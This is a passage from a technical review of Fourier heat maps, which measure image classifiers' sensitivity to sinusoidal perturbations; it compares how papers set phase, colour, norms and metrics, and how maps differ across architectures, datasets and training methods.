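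Vaish and colleagues write that they multiply each pattern by a number r drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, separately for each channel, instead of by a random sign. This would make the strength vary from image to image. If the three channels shared one value, a cell at nominal norm v would average the error over all norms from 0 to v. For the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, interpolating between the means gives a mean error of about 42% at a nominal norm of 4, instead of 68%. With separate values, the root-mean-square norm would still be only 58% of v. A map made this way would saturate at a higher v, and its values would not be comparable with those of Yin and colleagues at the same v. The description may just contain a slip, though, because Vaish and colleagues cite the original procedure, and the set {−1, 1} differs from the interval [−1, 1] only in its brackets.

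### Phase

Tsuzuku and Sato's algorithm implies a phase of 45 degrees. Soklaski and colleagues write the pattern as $\cos(\theta - \varphi)$ and give $\varphi$ as π/4 (45 degrees) in their main text, but their appendix gives 270 degrees for all tests, including heat maps. They trained on phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so either value fits their statement that the test phase was absent from training. The documentation for software from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Soklaski and colleagues' institution, shows patterns with a phase of 45 degrees, but it does not show which phase the published maps used.

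Soklaski and colleagues also state that their implementation is equivalent to that of Yin and colleagues. If so, the maps by Yin and colleagues also use a specific phase, although their definition allows any phase.

Vaish and colleagues' formula for their training patterns puts π/4 inside the bracket that is multiplied by the frequency. Read literally, this shifts every pattern by the same distance, so the phase changes with the frequency. With π/4 outside the bracket, the formula becomes $\sin(\theta - \pi/4)$, which equals $-\cos(\theta + \pi/4)$ and so gives Tsuzuku and Sato's stripes with the sign reversed.

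Some phases fail at the four frequencies that are their own mirrors, such as the checkerboard. There, θ is a multiple of 180 degrees at every pixel, so

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \pm\cos\varphi$$

everywhere. Before scaling, the pattern is strongest at phase 0, has 71% of that strength at 45 degrees and vanishes at 90 and 270 degrees. Scaling to a fixed norm removes these differences, so every phase that leaves a pattern at all produces the same one, up to its sign. At 270 degrees, however, a program would have to divide by zero, or it would magnify rounding errors into a meaningless pattern. The phase in Soklaski and colleagues' appendix therefore cannot apply to these four cells.

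The phase convention also affects the map's symmetry. If a program uses $\cos(\theta + 45°)$ in one cell, it uses $\cos(-\theta + 45°)$ in the mirror cell, because θ changes sign there. This equals $\cos(\theta - 45°)$, which is the same stripes moved by a quarter of a cycle. Tsuzuku and Sato's algorithm does this, so differences between the two halves of their maps may reflect phase as well as sampling noise. With random signs, the two cells together cover four evenly spaced stripe positions, and averaging the cells would reduce the influence of phase.

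None of these papers compares maps of one network at several phases. Changing the phase can completely remove a pattern's effect on a linear classifier. Phase should matter less for convolutional networks, because moving the stripes across an image is much like moving the image under fixed stripes, and training often includes random shifts. Tsuzuku and Sato, for example, padded each CIFAR image by four pixels per side and cropped it at random. A four-pixel shift is half a cycle for a pattern with four cycles across the image, but only an eighth of a cycle for a pattern with one. Phase should therefore matter most for the broadest patterns. With one cycle across the image, it determines whether the bright band covers the middle, where the object usually is, or the edges.

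Some fine patterns may be exceptions. Shifting the eight bars described above by one pixel changes their phase by 90 degrees, so no whole-pixel shift turns the 0-degree version into the 45-degree version.

A network that Soklaski and colleagues trained on Fourier patterns provides indirect evidence that phase has a limited effect. The training patterns had three phases. When the network was tested on patterns of norm 1 at a different phase, its mean error was 6%, compared with 5.2% on clean images, so its robustness extended to the new phase, at least on average. This is weaker evidence about networks without such training, which may still make more errors at some phases than at others.

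### Colour

Tsuzuku and Sato add the same pattern with the same sign to the red, green and blue channels, while Yin and colleagues give each channel its own random sign. Soklaski and colleagues call these two versions channel-aligned and random-flip, and drew both kinds of map for the same networks.

An aligned pattern raises and lowers all three channels together, producing light and dark stripes. When each channel gets a random sign, all three signs match in only two of the eight possible combinations. In the other six, one channel has the opposite sign to the other two. The stripes are then yellow and blue if that channel is blue, magenta and green if it is green, and cyan and red if it is red.

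These mixed patterns also change brightness, but only a third as much as aligned patterns do, if brightness is the plain average of the three channels. Brightness accounts for one ninth of a mixed pattern's squared norm, and colour for the other eight ninths. Averaged over all eight combinations, brightness accounts for one third of the squared norm of a random-flip perturbation. The total norm is the same as that of an aligned perturbation.

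Soklaski and colleagues found that aligned patterns tended to do more damage at high frequencies, and random-flip patterns at middle and low ones. The AugMix network looked somewhat more robust than the naturally trained one under random-flip patterns, but aligned high-frequency patterns of norm 2 raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 80%. They point out that earlier work, including Yin and colleagues', tested only random flips and so missed this weakness.

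Soklaski and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One possible reason is that most fine detail in photographs consists of brightness changes shared by the three channels. A network would then learn to use fine brightness patterns and could largely ignore fine colour patterns. Separate maps for the aligned pattern and the three mixed ones would help to test this idea. Each map should use the same signs for every image. Soklaski and colleagues' comparison changes more than colour, because their aligned maps apply an identical pattern to all images, while random flips also average over two positions of the stripes.

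The colour rule makes it harder to compare maps from the founding papers. If Tsuzuku and Sato's map of a network shows more high-frequency damage than a map by Yin and colleagues, some of the difference may come from the aligned colour channels.

### What each cell records

The fooling ratio and the error rate differ by at most the clean error rate. Let a be the share of images whose prediction changes from right to wrong, b the share that change from wrong to right, and c the share that change from one wrong label to another. With a clean error rate of e, the fooling ratio is a + b + c and the new error rate is e + a − b. The difference is 2b + c − e, which lies between −e and e because b + c cannot exceed e. The choice between the two measures therefore matters little for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of 4%. It can matter more on ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues' naturally trained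 network had a clean error of 24%.

The code that Yin and colleagues released, *frequency analysis*, can also record a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the true label a lower probability. The loss can keep rising after nearly all predictions are wrong, so it saturates less than the error rate. But it also depends on how confident the network is, so two networks that make the same errors can have different loss maps.

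Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used a relative measure to compare pruned networks, which keep only some of their weights, with the full (dense) network. If P is the pruned network's error rate at a given frequency and Q is the dense network's, the degradation rate is

$$100\,\% \times \left(\frac{P}{Q} - 1\right)$$

A rise in error from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, but a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 17%. The measure therefore gives more weight to frequencies at which the dense network makes few errors, and it cannot rise much where the dense network is already near chance. For one older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, Ueno and colleagues report degradation of 9.45% at low frequencies and 3.80% at high ones. Without the dense network's error rates, we cannot tell from these figures whether pruning added more errors at low or high frequencies.

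The size of the frequency band also matters. Ueno and colleagues define low frequencies by |i| + |j| ≤ 8, which covers 145 of the 1,024 cells in a full CIFAR-10 grid, or 14%. But the overall averages in their table are consistent with a low band containing about 22% of the cells.

### Sampling error

If a cell's true error rate is p, an estimate from n images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5 percentage points for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 1.6 for 1,000 images and about 4.4 for a minibatch of 128. For a difference between two cells measured on separate images, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

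Tsuzuku and Sato drew a new minibatch for every cell, so neighbouring cells differ in images as well as frequency. Using the same images throughout makes comparisons between cells or networks more precise, because an unusually hard set of images then affects all the results being compared. Soklaski and colleagues used every test image, which is also the default in the *FourierHeatmap* software listed in the Ecosyste.ms index.

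Noise also inflates the highest value in a map, because the top cell is likely to have had a favourable sample. Tsuzuku and Sato's CIFAR-10 maps showed fooling ratios near 90% for some frequencies in a Wide ResNet and a VGG network. When they evaluated the best frequency for each network as an attack, the ratios were 82.3% and 72.2%. Selection from noisy estimates probably explains part of the drop. Evaluating the top cell again on fresh images avoids this bias.

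None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs. Soklaski and colleagues trained each network four times with different random seeds and reported averages.

### Clipping and layout

Clipping matters most in very dark and very bright areas. On a black background, pixel values cannot fall, so clipping removes the negative half of the wave and leaves the crests. This reduces the wave's l2 norm there to 71% of its original value. Half of the remaining squared norm is at the tested frequency, about 41% is an overall brightening, and most of the rest is at twice the tested frequency. At norm 4 on CIFAR-10, clipping can affect any pixel within 45 steps of black or white. Clipping therefore affects datasets with plain black backgrounds, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, more than photographs with many mid-tones.

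Placing low frequencies at the centre or in the corners changes only the map's appearance, but cropping the map removes information. The central 63 × 63 cells of an ImageNet map reach 31 cycles along each axis, out of a possible 112. At 31 cycles, each stripe pair is about seven pixels wide, and pairs of that width would repeat between four and five times across a CIFAR-10 image. The edge of the cropped map therefore does not show how the network responds to the finest patterns. The option in *FourierHeatmap* to leave out the outermost cells also removes the highest frequencies.

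### Settings a published map should report

The published descriptions differ in how much they specify. The table covers the maps these groups drew for CIFAR-10.

| Source | Strength per channel | Phase | Signs across channels | Main value in each cell | Images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and Sato | peak 10/255 | 45 degrees | same | fooling ratio | one minibatch |
| Yin and colleagues | l2 norm 4 | open | independent | error rate | 1,000 |
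| Soklaski and colleagues | l2 norms up to 4 | 45 or 270 degrees | same, and independent | error rate | full test set |
| Ueno and colleagues | none given | none given | none given | error rate, degradation rate | none given |

To let others repeat and compare a map, its publication should give:

- the image size, the pixel scale and the norm per channel, with the corresponding peak, and whether the strength is fixed or random;
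- the phase, including how the program handles the four frequencies that are their own mirrors;
- whether the colour channels share a sign, and whether the sign varies between images;
- whether clipping takes place, and whether the pattern is added before or after the network's own rescaling;
- the quantity in each cell, its value on clean images, the number of images, whether all cells use the same ones, and the number of training runs;
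- the position of the lowest frequency, any cropping, and a colour scale that stays the same for all networks in the comparison.

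## Maps compared across architectures and datasets

Linear theory suggests that some sinusoids disturb convolutional networks unusually strongly. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped networks on six datasets to test whether this holds for trained networks. Later maps by other groups show that the training images also strongly affect this sensitivity.

### Convolutional networks on small images

Five of the six datasets contain images of 28 or 32 pixels per side: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (with 10 and 100 classes). Tsuzuku and Sato trained four convolutional networks on each. LeNet is a small design from 1998, VGG is a plain stack of 3 × 3 convolutional layers, Wide ResNet has skip connections, and DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones.

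They used one minibatch to compute each cell of a map, then took the frequency with the highest fooling ratio in each map and evaluated it as an attack. As a control, they added random noise with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. The table gives the percentage of labels that the chosen pattern changed, with the figure for random noise in brackets. Peaks are in brightness steps out of 255.

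| Dataset | Peak | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN | 30 | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

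On CIFAR-10, the chosen sinusoid changed at least nine times as many labels as the noise did for every network tested. On CIFAR-100, the factor was between three and six, partly because noise alone changed more labels.

The comparison with noise favours the sinusoid in two ways. First, if the noise is uniform between its limits, a sinusoid with the same peak has an l2 norm 1.22 times as large. Second, the sinusoid is the worst of about a thousand candidates, while the noise is a typical direction. But even an average sinusoid seems to do more damage than noise. In the tests by Soklaski and colleagues, sinusoids of norm 1 raised a Wide ResNet's mean error on CIFAR-10 from 5.7% to 24%. Tsuzuku and Sato's noise, with a norm of about 0.7, changed only 8.1% of a Wide ResNet's predicted labels. The difference in norm probably explains only part of that gap.

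The maps contain many sensitive cells. Tsuzuku and Sato point to hundreds of sensitive directions, all orthogonal (at right angles to one another in image space). Earlier work on universal perturbations had found tens. The two patterns in a mirror pair count separately because they are a quarter of a cycle apart in these maps and therefore orthogonal.

MNIST is the main exception, where three of the four networks kept nearly all their labels. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks learn the true signal better on such an easy, highly normalised dataset. Contrast may matter too, since a white stroke can differ from the black background by 255 grey levels and the pattern changes pixels by only 30. Clipping on the black background also weakens the pattern, but VGG still lost 83.7% of its labels on Fashion-MNIST, which has black backgrounds as well. The Wide ResNet lost 90.2% of its labels on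 MNIST, but random noise also changed more than half of them, so this network was fragile in general and the 90.2% is weak evidence of a particular sensitivity to sinusoids.

VGG's fooling ratio of exactly zero on SVHN is odd. A network that gives every image the same label would also have a ratio of zero under any perturbation, and the paper lists no clean accuracies that would rule out that VGG does this.

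Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the lower ratios of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling, but the standard network designs fit that explanation poorly. VGG has five max-pooling layers, yet it was the most sensitive network on two of the datasets. The version of DenseNet for 32-pixel images downsamples its feature maps by average pooling.

### One frequency for four ImageNet networks

For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato mapped GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, VGG16 and DenseNet at a peak of 20 steps, then chose the frequency with the highest fooling ratio averaged across the four maps. At a peak of 10 steps, the sinusoid at this frequency changed 34.6% of labels for GoogLeNet, 36.8% for DenseNet, 38.7% for ResNet-50 and 49.7% for VGG16. Random noise changed between 8.2% and 11.5% of labels at the same peak, and 17% on average at a peak of 20 steps.

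Because a shared frequency works this well, the architectures must be vulnerable to some of the same frequencies. But the four networks were trained on the same images with similar procedures, so the overlap may come from the data as much as from convolution.

Earlier work had optimised universal perturbations using training images and a model. At the same peak amplitude, the best of these changed between 45.5% and 64.8% of labels, 11 to 19 percentage points more than the sinusoid. A single frequency therefore captures much, but not all, of what such an attack exploits.

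### Single pixels as a control

Tsuzuku and Sato repeated the mapping one pixel at a time to test whether any simple set of directions would fool the classifiers. They added 255, the full range of pixel values, to each pixel and clipped the result. The fooling ratio was almost 0% in all settings.

The strength of this single-pixel control depends on the dataset. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, brightening one pixel changes a channel by an l2 norm of at most 1, or only 0.5 if the pixel starts at mid-grey. The CIFAR sinusoids were roughly similar in size, with a norm of 0.89 per channel, so the contrast between 82% and almost nothing is striking. The control is much weaker on SVHN and ImageNet, where the sinusoids had norms of 2.7 and 12.4, which a single pixel can't reach.

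Changing a single pixel adds every frequency in equal strength. The failure of this change to fool networks on CIFAR is consistent with the networks being highly sensitive to particular frequencies, but also with their being insensitive to isolated dots and sensitive to any pattern that covers the whole image. Random noise covers the whole image and did little damage, which is evidence against the second explanation.

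### The comparison with a perceptron

As the other control, Tsuzuku and Sato tested the role of architecture by training a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. They mapped it in the same way on the small datasets, and in most cases its maps lacked the sensitive spots seen in those of the convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato took this as support for their theory, which depends on the shared weights of a convolution, and suggested that changing the architecture might defend against universal perturbations.

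The perceptron was trained on the same datasets and tested with patterns of the same size, so neither can explain the difference. The networks do differ in depth and training length. The Wide ResNet for CIFAR had 28 layers and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), while the perceptron trained for 50. However, LeNet is also shallow and had the same 50 epochs and learning-rate schedule as the perceptron, and the chosen patterns still changed 63.3% of its labels on CIFAR-10 and 83.4% on CIFAR-100. A shallow convolutional network can therefore be very sensitive even after a short training run.

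Comparing perceptrons with convolutional networks this way doesn't control for accuracy or margin. Perceptrons usually classify CIFAR images much less accurately than convolutional networks. Low accuracy doesn't by itself lower the fooling ratio, because the ratio counts any change in the predicted label. But the perceptron may have learned a smoother function, whose scores change little when the input changes. It would then keep its predicted labels under most small perturbations, sinusoidal or not.

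Testing both kinds of network with random noise could have settled this, but the published noise results cover only the four convolutional networks. If noise of the same size also changed fewer of the perceptron's labels, its blank map would indicate general stability. If noise affected both kinds of network equally, convolution would be a much stronger explanation for the difference between their maps. Another useful test would compare the networks using perturbations whose norm is scaled to each network's typical margin.

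### The same architecture on different datasets

Tsuzuku and Sato's results don't cleanly isolate the effect of the dataset, because on SVHN they used a smaller Wide ResNet and patterns three times as strong as on CIFAR. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, made a more closely matched comparison by training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and mapping both at an l2 norm of 4. The CIFAR-10 network erred most at middle to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to middle ones.

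The overall damage also differs. Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged accuracy over all frequencies, using 1,024 test images per frequency. The table shows their averages converted to error rates, in percent.

| Dataset | Clean | Norm 3 | Norm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.6 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 59.2 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 | 77.7 | 85.1 |

The CIFAR-10 values are within a point of the 60% and 68% that Soklaski and colleagues measured at the same norms for a different residual network, a Wide ResNet. By contrast, changing the dataset shifts the mean error at norm 4 by 46 points.

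The SVHN networks can be vulnerable despite their low mean. The pattern Tsuzuku and Sato chose changed 90.8% of a Wide ResNet's predicted labels on SVHN at a norm of only 2.7. The two results could both hold if the damage is concentrated in a small part of the map, such as the low frequencies.

Krishnamachari and colleagues describe SVHN as the easier task and say that CIFAR-10 requires high frequencies for the best accuracy. The images suggest a similar explanation, since house numbers consist of a few thick strokes that stay readable under fine stripes, while broad stripes can hide a stroke or resemble one. Training on SVHN also ran for 40 epochs, against 150 on CIFAR-10, and started with a learning rate ten times lower, so the images may not explain the whole contrast.

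### Two accounts of ImageNet

The results for ImageNet in the papers that introduced Fourier heat maps seem to conflict. Tsuzuku and Sato found their networks relatively robust at high frequencies and sensitive at low and middle ones. Yin and colleagues described a naturally trained ResNet-50 as highly sensitive "in all but the lowest frequencies".

Most of the disagreement comes from how much of the map each paper shows. Tsuzuku and Sato plotted all 224 × 224 frequencies, while Yin and colleagues' main figure shows the central 63 × 63, about 8% of the grid. The frequencies that Yin and colleagues call "all but the lowest" are therefore ones that Tsuzuku and Sato call low or middle.

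Yin and colleagues also mapped the full spectrum at norm 40. The area with an error of at least 95% lies around the centre, which implies lower error further out. They give no error rate for the outer cells, but their description and Tsuzuku and Sato's finding are both consistent with a network that tolerates very broad patterns, fails on a wide band of intermediate ones and makes somewhat fewer errors towards the finest.

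The other settings can't easily explain the conflict. The patterns were of similar strength, and the difference in colour rules should have had the opposite effect. Tsuzuku and Sato used channel-aligned patterns, which did more damage at high frequencies in Soklaski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, yet the ImageNet networks were relatively robust to these patterns at high frequencies.

A real difference from CIFAR-10 remains. Yin and colleagues used the same phrase for their naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, whose map covers the whole spectrum, down to stripes one pixel wide. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this with a different measure, the spectrum of adversarial perturbations. By that measure, a standard ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

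One possible cause is early downsampling. ResNet-50 begins with a stride-2 layer that uses 7 × 7 filters, while networks for CIFAR usually begin with 3 × 3 filters at full resolution. But VGG16 also begins with 3 × 3 filters at full resolution, and Tsuzuku and Sato included it among the networks that are relatively robust to fine patterns. The images may matter more than the downsampling. In a large photograph, objects cover many pixels, so a network can recognise them without detail at the scale of single pixels. Tsuzuku and Sato also resized their ImageNet training photographs at random, which changes how fine a texture appears. Training one architecture on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels would help separate these causes.

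### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and combines information across all of them through self-attention. The convolutional theory doesn't apply to most of its layers, but it does apply to the step that takes in the patches as input. In ViT-B, the base-size model, this step applies the same weights to each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which is a convolution with stride 16.

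For a 224-pixel image, this step makes all frequencies that agree modulo 14 vary in the same way from patch to patch, so they differ only in their channel values. The kernel is also much wider than 3 × 3. The response of an evenly weighted kernel 16 pixels wide falls from its peak to zero within 14 cells of the map, while the response of one 3 pixels wide takes about 75. A transformer's map could therefore contain finer structure than the map of a network built from small kernels.

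Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, used 1,000 ImageNet images to draw heat maps for the large transformer ViT L-16, the convolutional network BiT-m r101x3 and a ResNet-50. They list sensitivity to the Fourier spectrum as one of the properties that help explain ViT's greater robustness.

The comparison between ViT and ResNet-50 can't isolate the effect of self-attention. The ViT has about 305 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than ImageNet, before its final training on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters and was not trained on ImageNet-21k. ResNet-50 also has a higher error rate on clean images, about 24% compared with 15%, so its map would show more errors even if the added patterns had no effect.

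BiT is a better match for ViT, with 388 million parameters, the same kind of pre-training and a clean error of about 15%. However, ViT was trained with dropout, which switches off random units, and the Adam optimiser, while BiT used neither. If the maps of ViT and BiT look alike, scale and pre-training are more likely explanations than attention.

In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) mapped the smaller ViT-B on the full ImageNet validation set and found it highly sensitive at high frequencies. They used a norm of 15.7, as in the main figure of Yin and colleagues. This ViT-B has 87 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet, so it differs from Paul and Chen's transformer in size and training data. The gradients that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured for a ViT also show sensitivity at middle and high frequencies.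 Self-attention evidently doesn't guarantee tolerance of high-frequency perturbations.

Another experiment by Bai and colleagues makes this result more surprising. They removed either the high or the low frequencies from the test images and compared ViT-B with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. ViT-B was more accurate than both ResNets when only the low frequencies remained, and less accurate when only the high ones did. A network that extracts little useful information from a frequency can still be disrupted by a strong pattern at that frequency, and the heat map measures only this disruption.

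As printed, the formula for the low-pass filter in that experiment keeps a frequency if either of its two coordinates is small. The filtered images would then still contain fine stripes that run exactly horizontally or vertically, which count as high frequencies in a heat map.

### Maps from 2025 and 2026

*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies Yin and colleagues' procedure to networks trained with DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers on unlabelled images. It compares ordinary DINOv2 training with a faster version that starts with coarse image content. The faster version had lower error rates at high and medium frequencies, and much lower ones near the centre of the map, but it was more vulnerable in the "mid-to-high frequency range". These bands are described without numerical limits, so the reported gain at medium and high frequencies and the loss between them are hard to locate on the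 map. The tests used 100 ImageNet classes, so their error rates can't be compared directly with those for all 1,000.

Ueno and colleagues mapped one full network and four pruned ones on CIFAR-10. Their own pruning method increased the error less at low frequencies than the other three did. They note that this is consistent with the method's better results on corrupted photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, although they drew no maps for those networks. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that pruning affects the same frequencies on both datasets, because networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet respond differently to fine patterns. Showing this would require maps of the ImageNet networks.

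## Maps compared across training methods

A network's Fourier heat map can change greatly with the training method, even if the architecture and dataset stay the same. Several groups have used these comparisons to explain why a training method makes networks more robust. Most found that robustness improved over a large part of the map, with smaller losses elsewhere. The losses are harder to interpret because some training methods also make a network less accurate on clean images.

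### Gaussian noise and adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues compared three versions of Wide ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers. The first was trained naturally, with only flips and crops. The second was trained with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise to every pixel of the training images, with a standard deviation that varied at random between 0 and 0.1. The third was trained adversarially. They mapped all three with perturbations of norm 4, using 1,000 test images per frequency.

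The Gaussian-augmented and adversarially trained networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies than the naturally trained one, but the blue area of low error at the centre of their maps was smaller. Yin and colleagues call this loss at the lowest frequencies "subtle but distinct".

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while photographs have little content at high frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail the most. Yin and colleagues propose that both training methods teach the network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad gradients. The network then makes more errors when a pattern disturbs those gradients.

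The improvement at high frequencies holds for patterns much stronger than the noise used in training. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel also has a standard deviation of 0.1 along any single Fourier basis image. A pattern of norm 4 is 40 times as large, so the training noise almost never contained a component that strong along a single basis image. The network seems to have become less responsive to fine patterns in general.

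### Noise and AutoAugment on ImageNet

Yin and colleagues mapped three versions of ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet validation set, using perturbations of norm 15.7. Gaussian augmentation, here with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, again reduced errors at the higher frequencies shown and increased them at the lowest.

Yin and colleagues trained the third network with AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of image transformations learned for accuracy on clean images. They removed the brightness and contrast transformations because the corruption benchmarks also contain them. The AutoAugment network had the largest area of low and moderate error around the centre of the map, so it handled low to middle frequencies better than the other two. It was still worse than the naturally trained network at some frequencies.

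The ImageNet comparison is more precise than the CIFAR-10 one because it uses 50,000 images rather than 1,000. The standard error of a cell is at most 0.22 percentage points on ImageNet, compared with about 1.6 on CIFAR-10. A small loss in one CIFAR-10 cell could therefore be chance, but a smaller blue area in both retrained networks is less likely to be.

### A check with bands of noise

Yin and colleagues also tested the three CIFAR-10 networks with noise that mixed many frequencies with random phases. For each colour channel, they drew Gaussian noise, kept only the frequencies inside a square of the Fourier spectrum and scaled the result to norm 8. They varied the square's width, which they call the bandwidth, and centred the square on the lowest frequency in one series and on the highest in the other.

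A low-frequency square of bandwidth 3 contains the uniform tint and the eight cells around it, which represent four striped patterns. When the noise was limited to these frequencies, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two networks, but both did far better than it on high-frequency noise.

The noise is strong, with a root-mean-square change of 64 brightness steps per pixel. But at bandwidth 3, its total norm is spread over the tint and the four patterns, so each pattern has a norm of about 3.8, close to the 4 used for the heat map. At bandwidth 31, the same total norm is spread over 961 cells, and each striped pattern has a norm of about 0.36. The error can therefore change as the band widens because each pattern gets weaker, as well as because frequencies are added.

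With low-frequency noise, the naturally trained network had less than half the error of either the Gaussian-augmented or the adversarially trained network, but the three already differed on clean images, where their error rates were 3.7%, 6.3% and 12.8% respectively. The naturally trained network had 59% of the Gaussian-augmented network's error on clean images and less than 50% with the noise, so the noise widened the relative gap between them. The result is weaker evidence for the comparison with the adversarially trained network, because the naturally trained network already had less than a third of that network's error on clean images.

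### Maps of the hidden layers

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues drew their hidden-layer maps for each of these CIFAR-10 networks. The maps show how much each pattern changes the output of the first convolution, the output of each of the three groups of residual blocks, and the logits, which are the class scores the network uses to pick a label.

Maps of the first convolution's output can help locate the effect of training. In a standard Wide ResNet, no activation function comes before this output, so linear theory applies almost exactly and the map has to be smooth. If two networks have similar maps at this layer but different error maps, training must have changed how the later layers handle the Fourier patterns.

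Layer maps also exclude the network's errors on clean images, so a pattern with no effect gets a value of zero, however accurate the network is.

The absolute values in these maps are hard to compare between networks. Doubling one layer's output and halving the next layer's weights can double the values in the earlier layer's map without changing any prediction. Comparing response strength between networks would require a common scale, such as the typical distance between a layer's outputs for two different photographs. Even a large change in the logits may not change the predicted label, because raising all class scores equally leaves it the same.

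The appendix includes maps for AutoAugment and for a network trained on "fog noise". This is random noise whose strength at each frequency matches that of the artificial fog in CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of corrupted images. Training on this mainly low-frequency noise made the network more robust to low-frequency patterns, but not to fog itself. Whether noise training weakens a network at low frequencies therefore depends on which frequencies the noise contains.

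### Adversarial training compared with filtered images

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the comparison to CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with images of 64 × 64 pixels. It compares ResNet-18 networks after natural training, adversarial training and natural training on filtered images. The adversarial perturbations changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The filter kept only the central quarter of the Fourier spectrum, which removed fine detail from the images.

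On both CIFAR datasets, the naturally trained networks were sensitive to low and high frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet, the naturally trained network was much more sensitive to low frequencies than to high ones. The adversarially trained networks were less sensitive than the naturally trained ones over most of the map, and their remaining sensitivity was to low frequencies. The networks trained on filtered images were also sensitive to low frequencies.

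The networks trained on filtered images are a useful control because they were trained without added noise or adversarial perturbations. Evidently, a network can become sensitive mainly to low frequencies just by learning to classify without fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on filtered images was about as accurate on ordinary test images (92.0%) as on filtered ones (91.5%), so the fine detail in natural photographs made little difference to it. The shape of a heat map alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the same thing as an adversarially trained one.

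### Training on the test patterns

Training on sinusoids is a more direct way to improve a heat map. Vaish and colleagues call their version Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation. They add a wave to each colour channel of a training image, choosing its frequency and direction at random and drawing its strength from an exponential distribution, so weak waves are more common than strong ones. The network trains on both these images and conventionally augmented ones, with equal weight in the loss.

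In Fourier heat maps of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the network with standard training was very sensitive at low and middle-to-high frequencies. It remained vulnerable in these ranges with PRIME or TrivialAugment, two methods that apply random image transformations. Adding Fourier waves to either method made the network more robust, especially at middle-to-high frequencies. The waves also improved robustness at low and middle-to-high frequencies in a compact convolutional transformer, which combines convolution with self-attention.

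Improvement on this test is unsurprising, because the training images contained similar patterns. But in training, each colour channel has its own frequency, while a heat map uses the same frequency in all three. The training frequencies also vary continuously, so most of them fall between the cells of the map.

The ResNet's design also suggests that the network learned something general. During training, images with added waves pass through their own batch normalisation layers, while conventionally augmented images use the main ones. At test time, Vaish and colleagues use only the main layers, even for images with added patterns, so the gain must come from the weights that both kinds of image share, mainly those of the convolutions.

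### Starting with coarse images

*FastDINOv2* (2025) introduces fine detail late in the training of a vision transformer. The first 75% of training uses images reduced from 224 to 112 pixels per side. The rest uses full-size images in which Gaussian noise covers a random square.

This schedule led to lower errors than ordinary DINOv2 training in most frequency bands, but higher errors in the middle-to-high range. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 78.4% for the new schedule and 78.6% for the baseline, so differences in accuracy can explain very little of the difference between the maps.

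The cause of the difference is less clear, because the new schedule combines small images with patches of noise. Tests on corrupted images suggest that the two have opposite effects at high frequencies, because the noise patches improved accuracy on noisy images while the small images alone reduced it. Heat maps of models trained with only one of these changes would show which one causes the weakness in the middle-to-high range.

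The maps also used only five images per class, or 500 in total, so each cell has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a broad region of higher error but not to compare individual cells.

### When clean accuracy also differs

An error-rate map includes the errors a network makes on clean images, so networks with different clean accuracy start from different baselines. The table lists clean error rates, in percent, for the main comparisons.

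| Source and dataset | Comparison | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | natural, Gaussian | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | natural, adversarial | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | natural, Gaussian | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | natural, AutoAugment | 23.8 | 22.8 |
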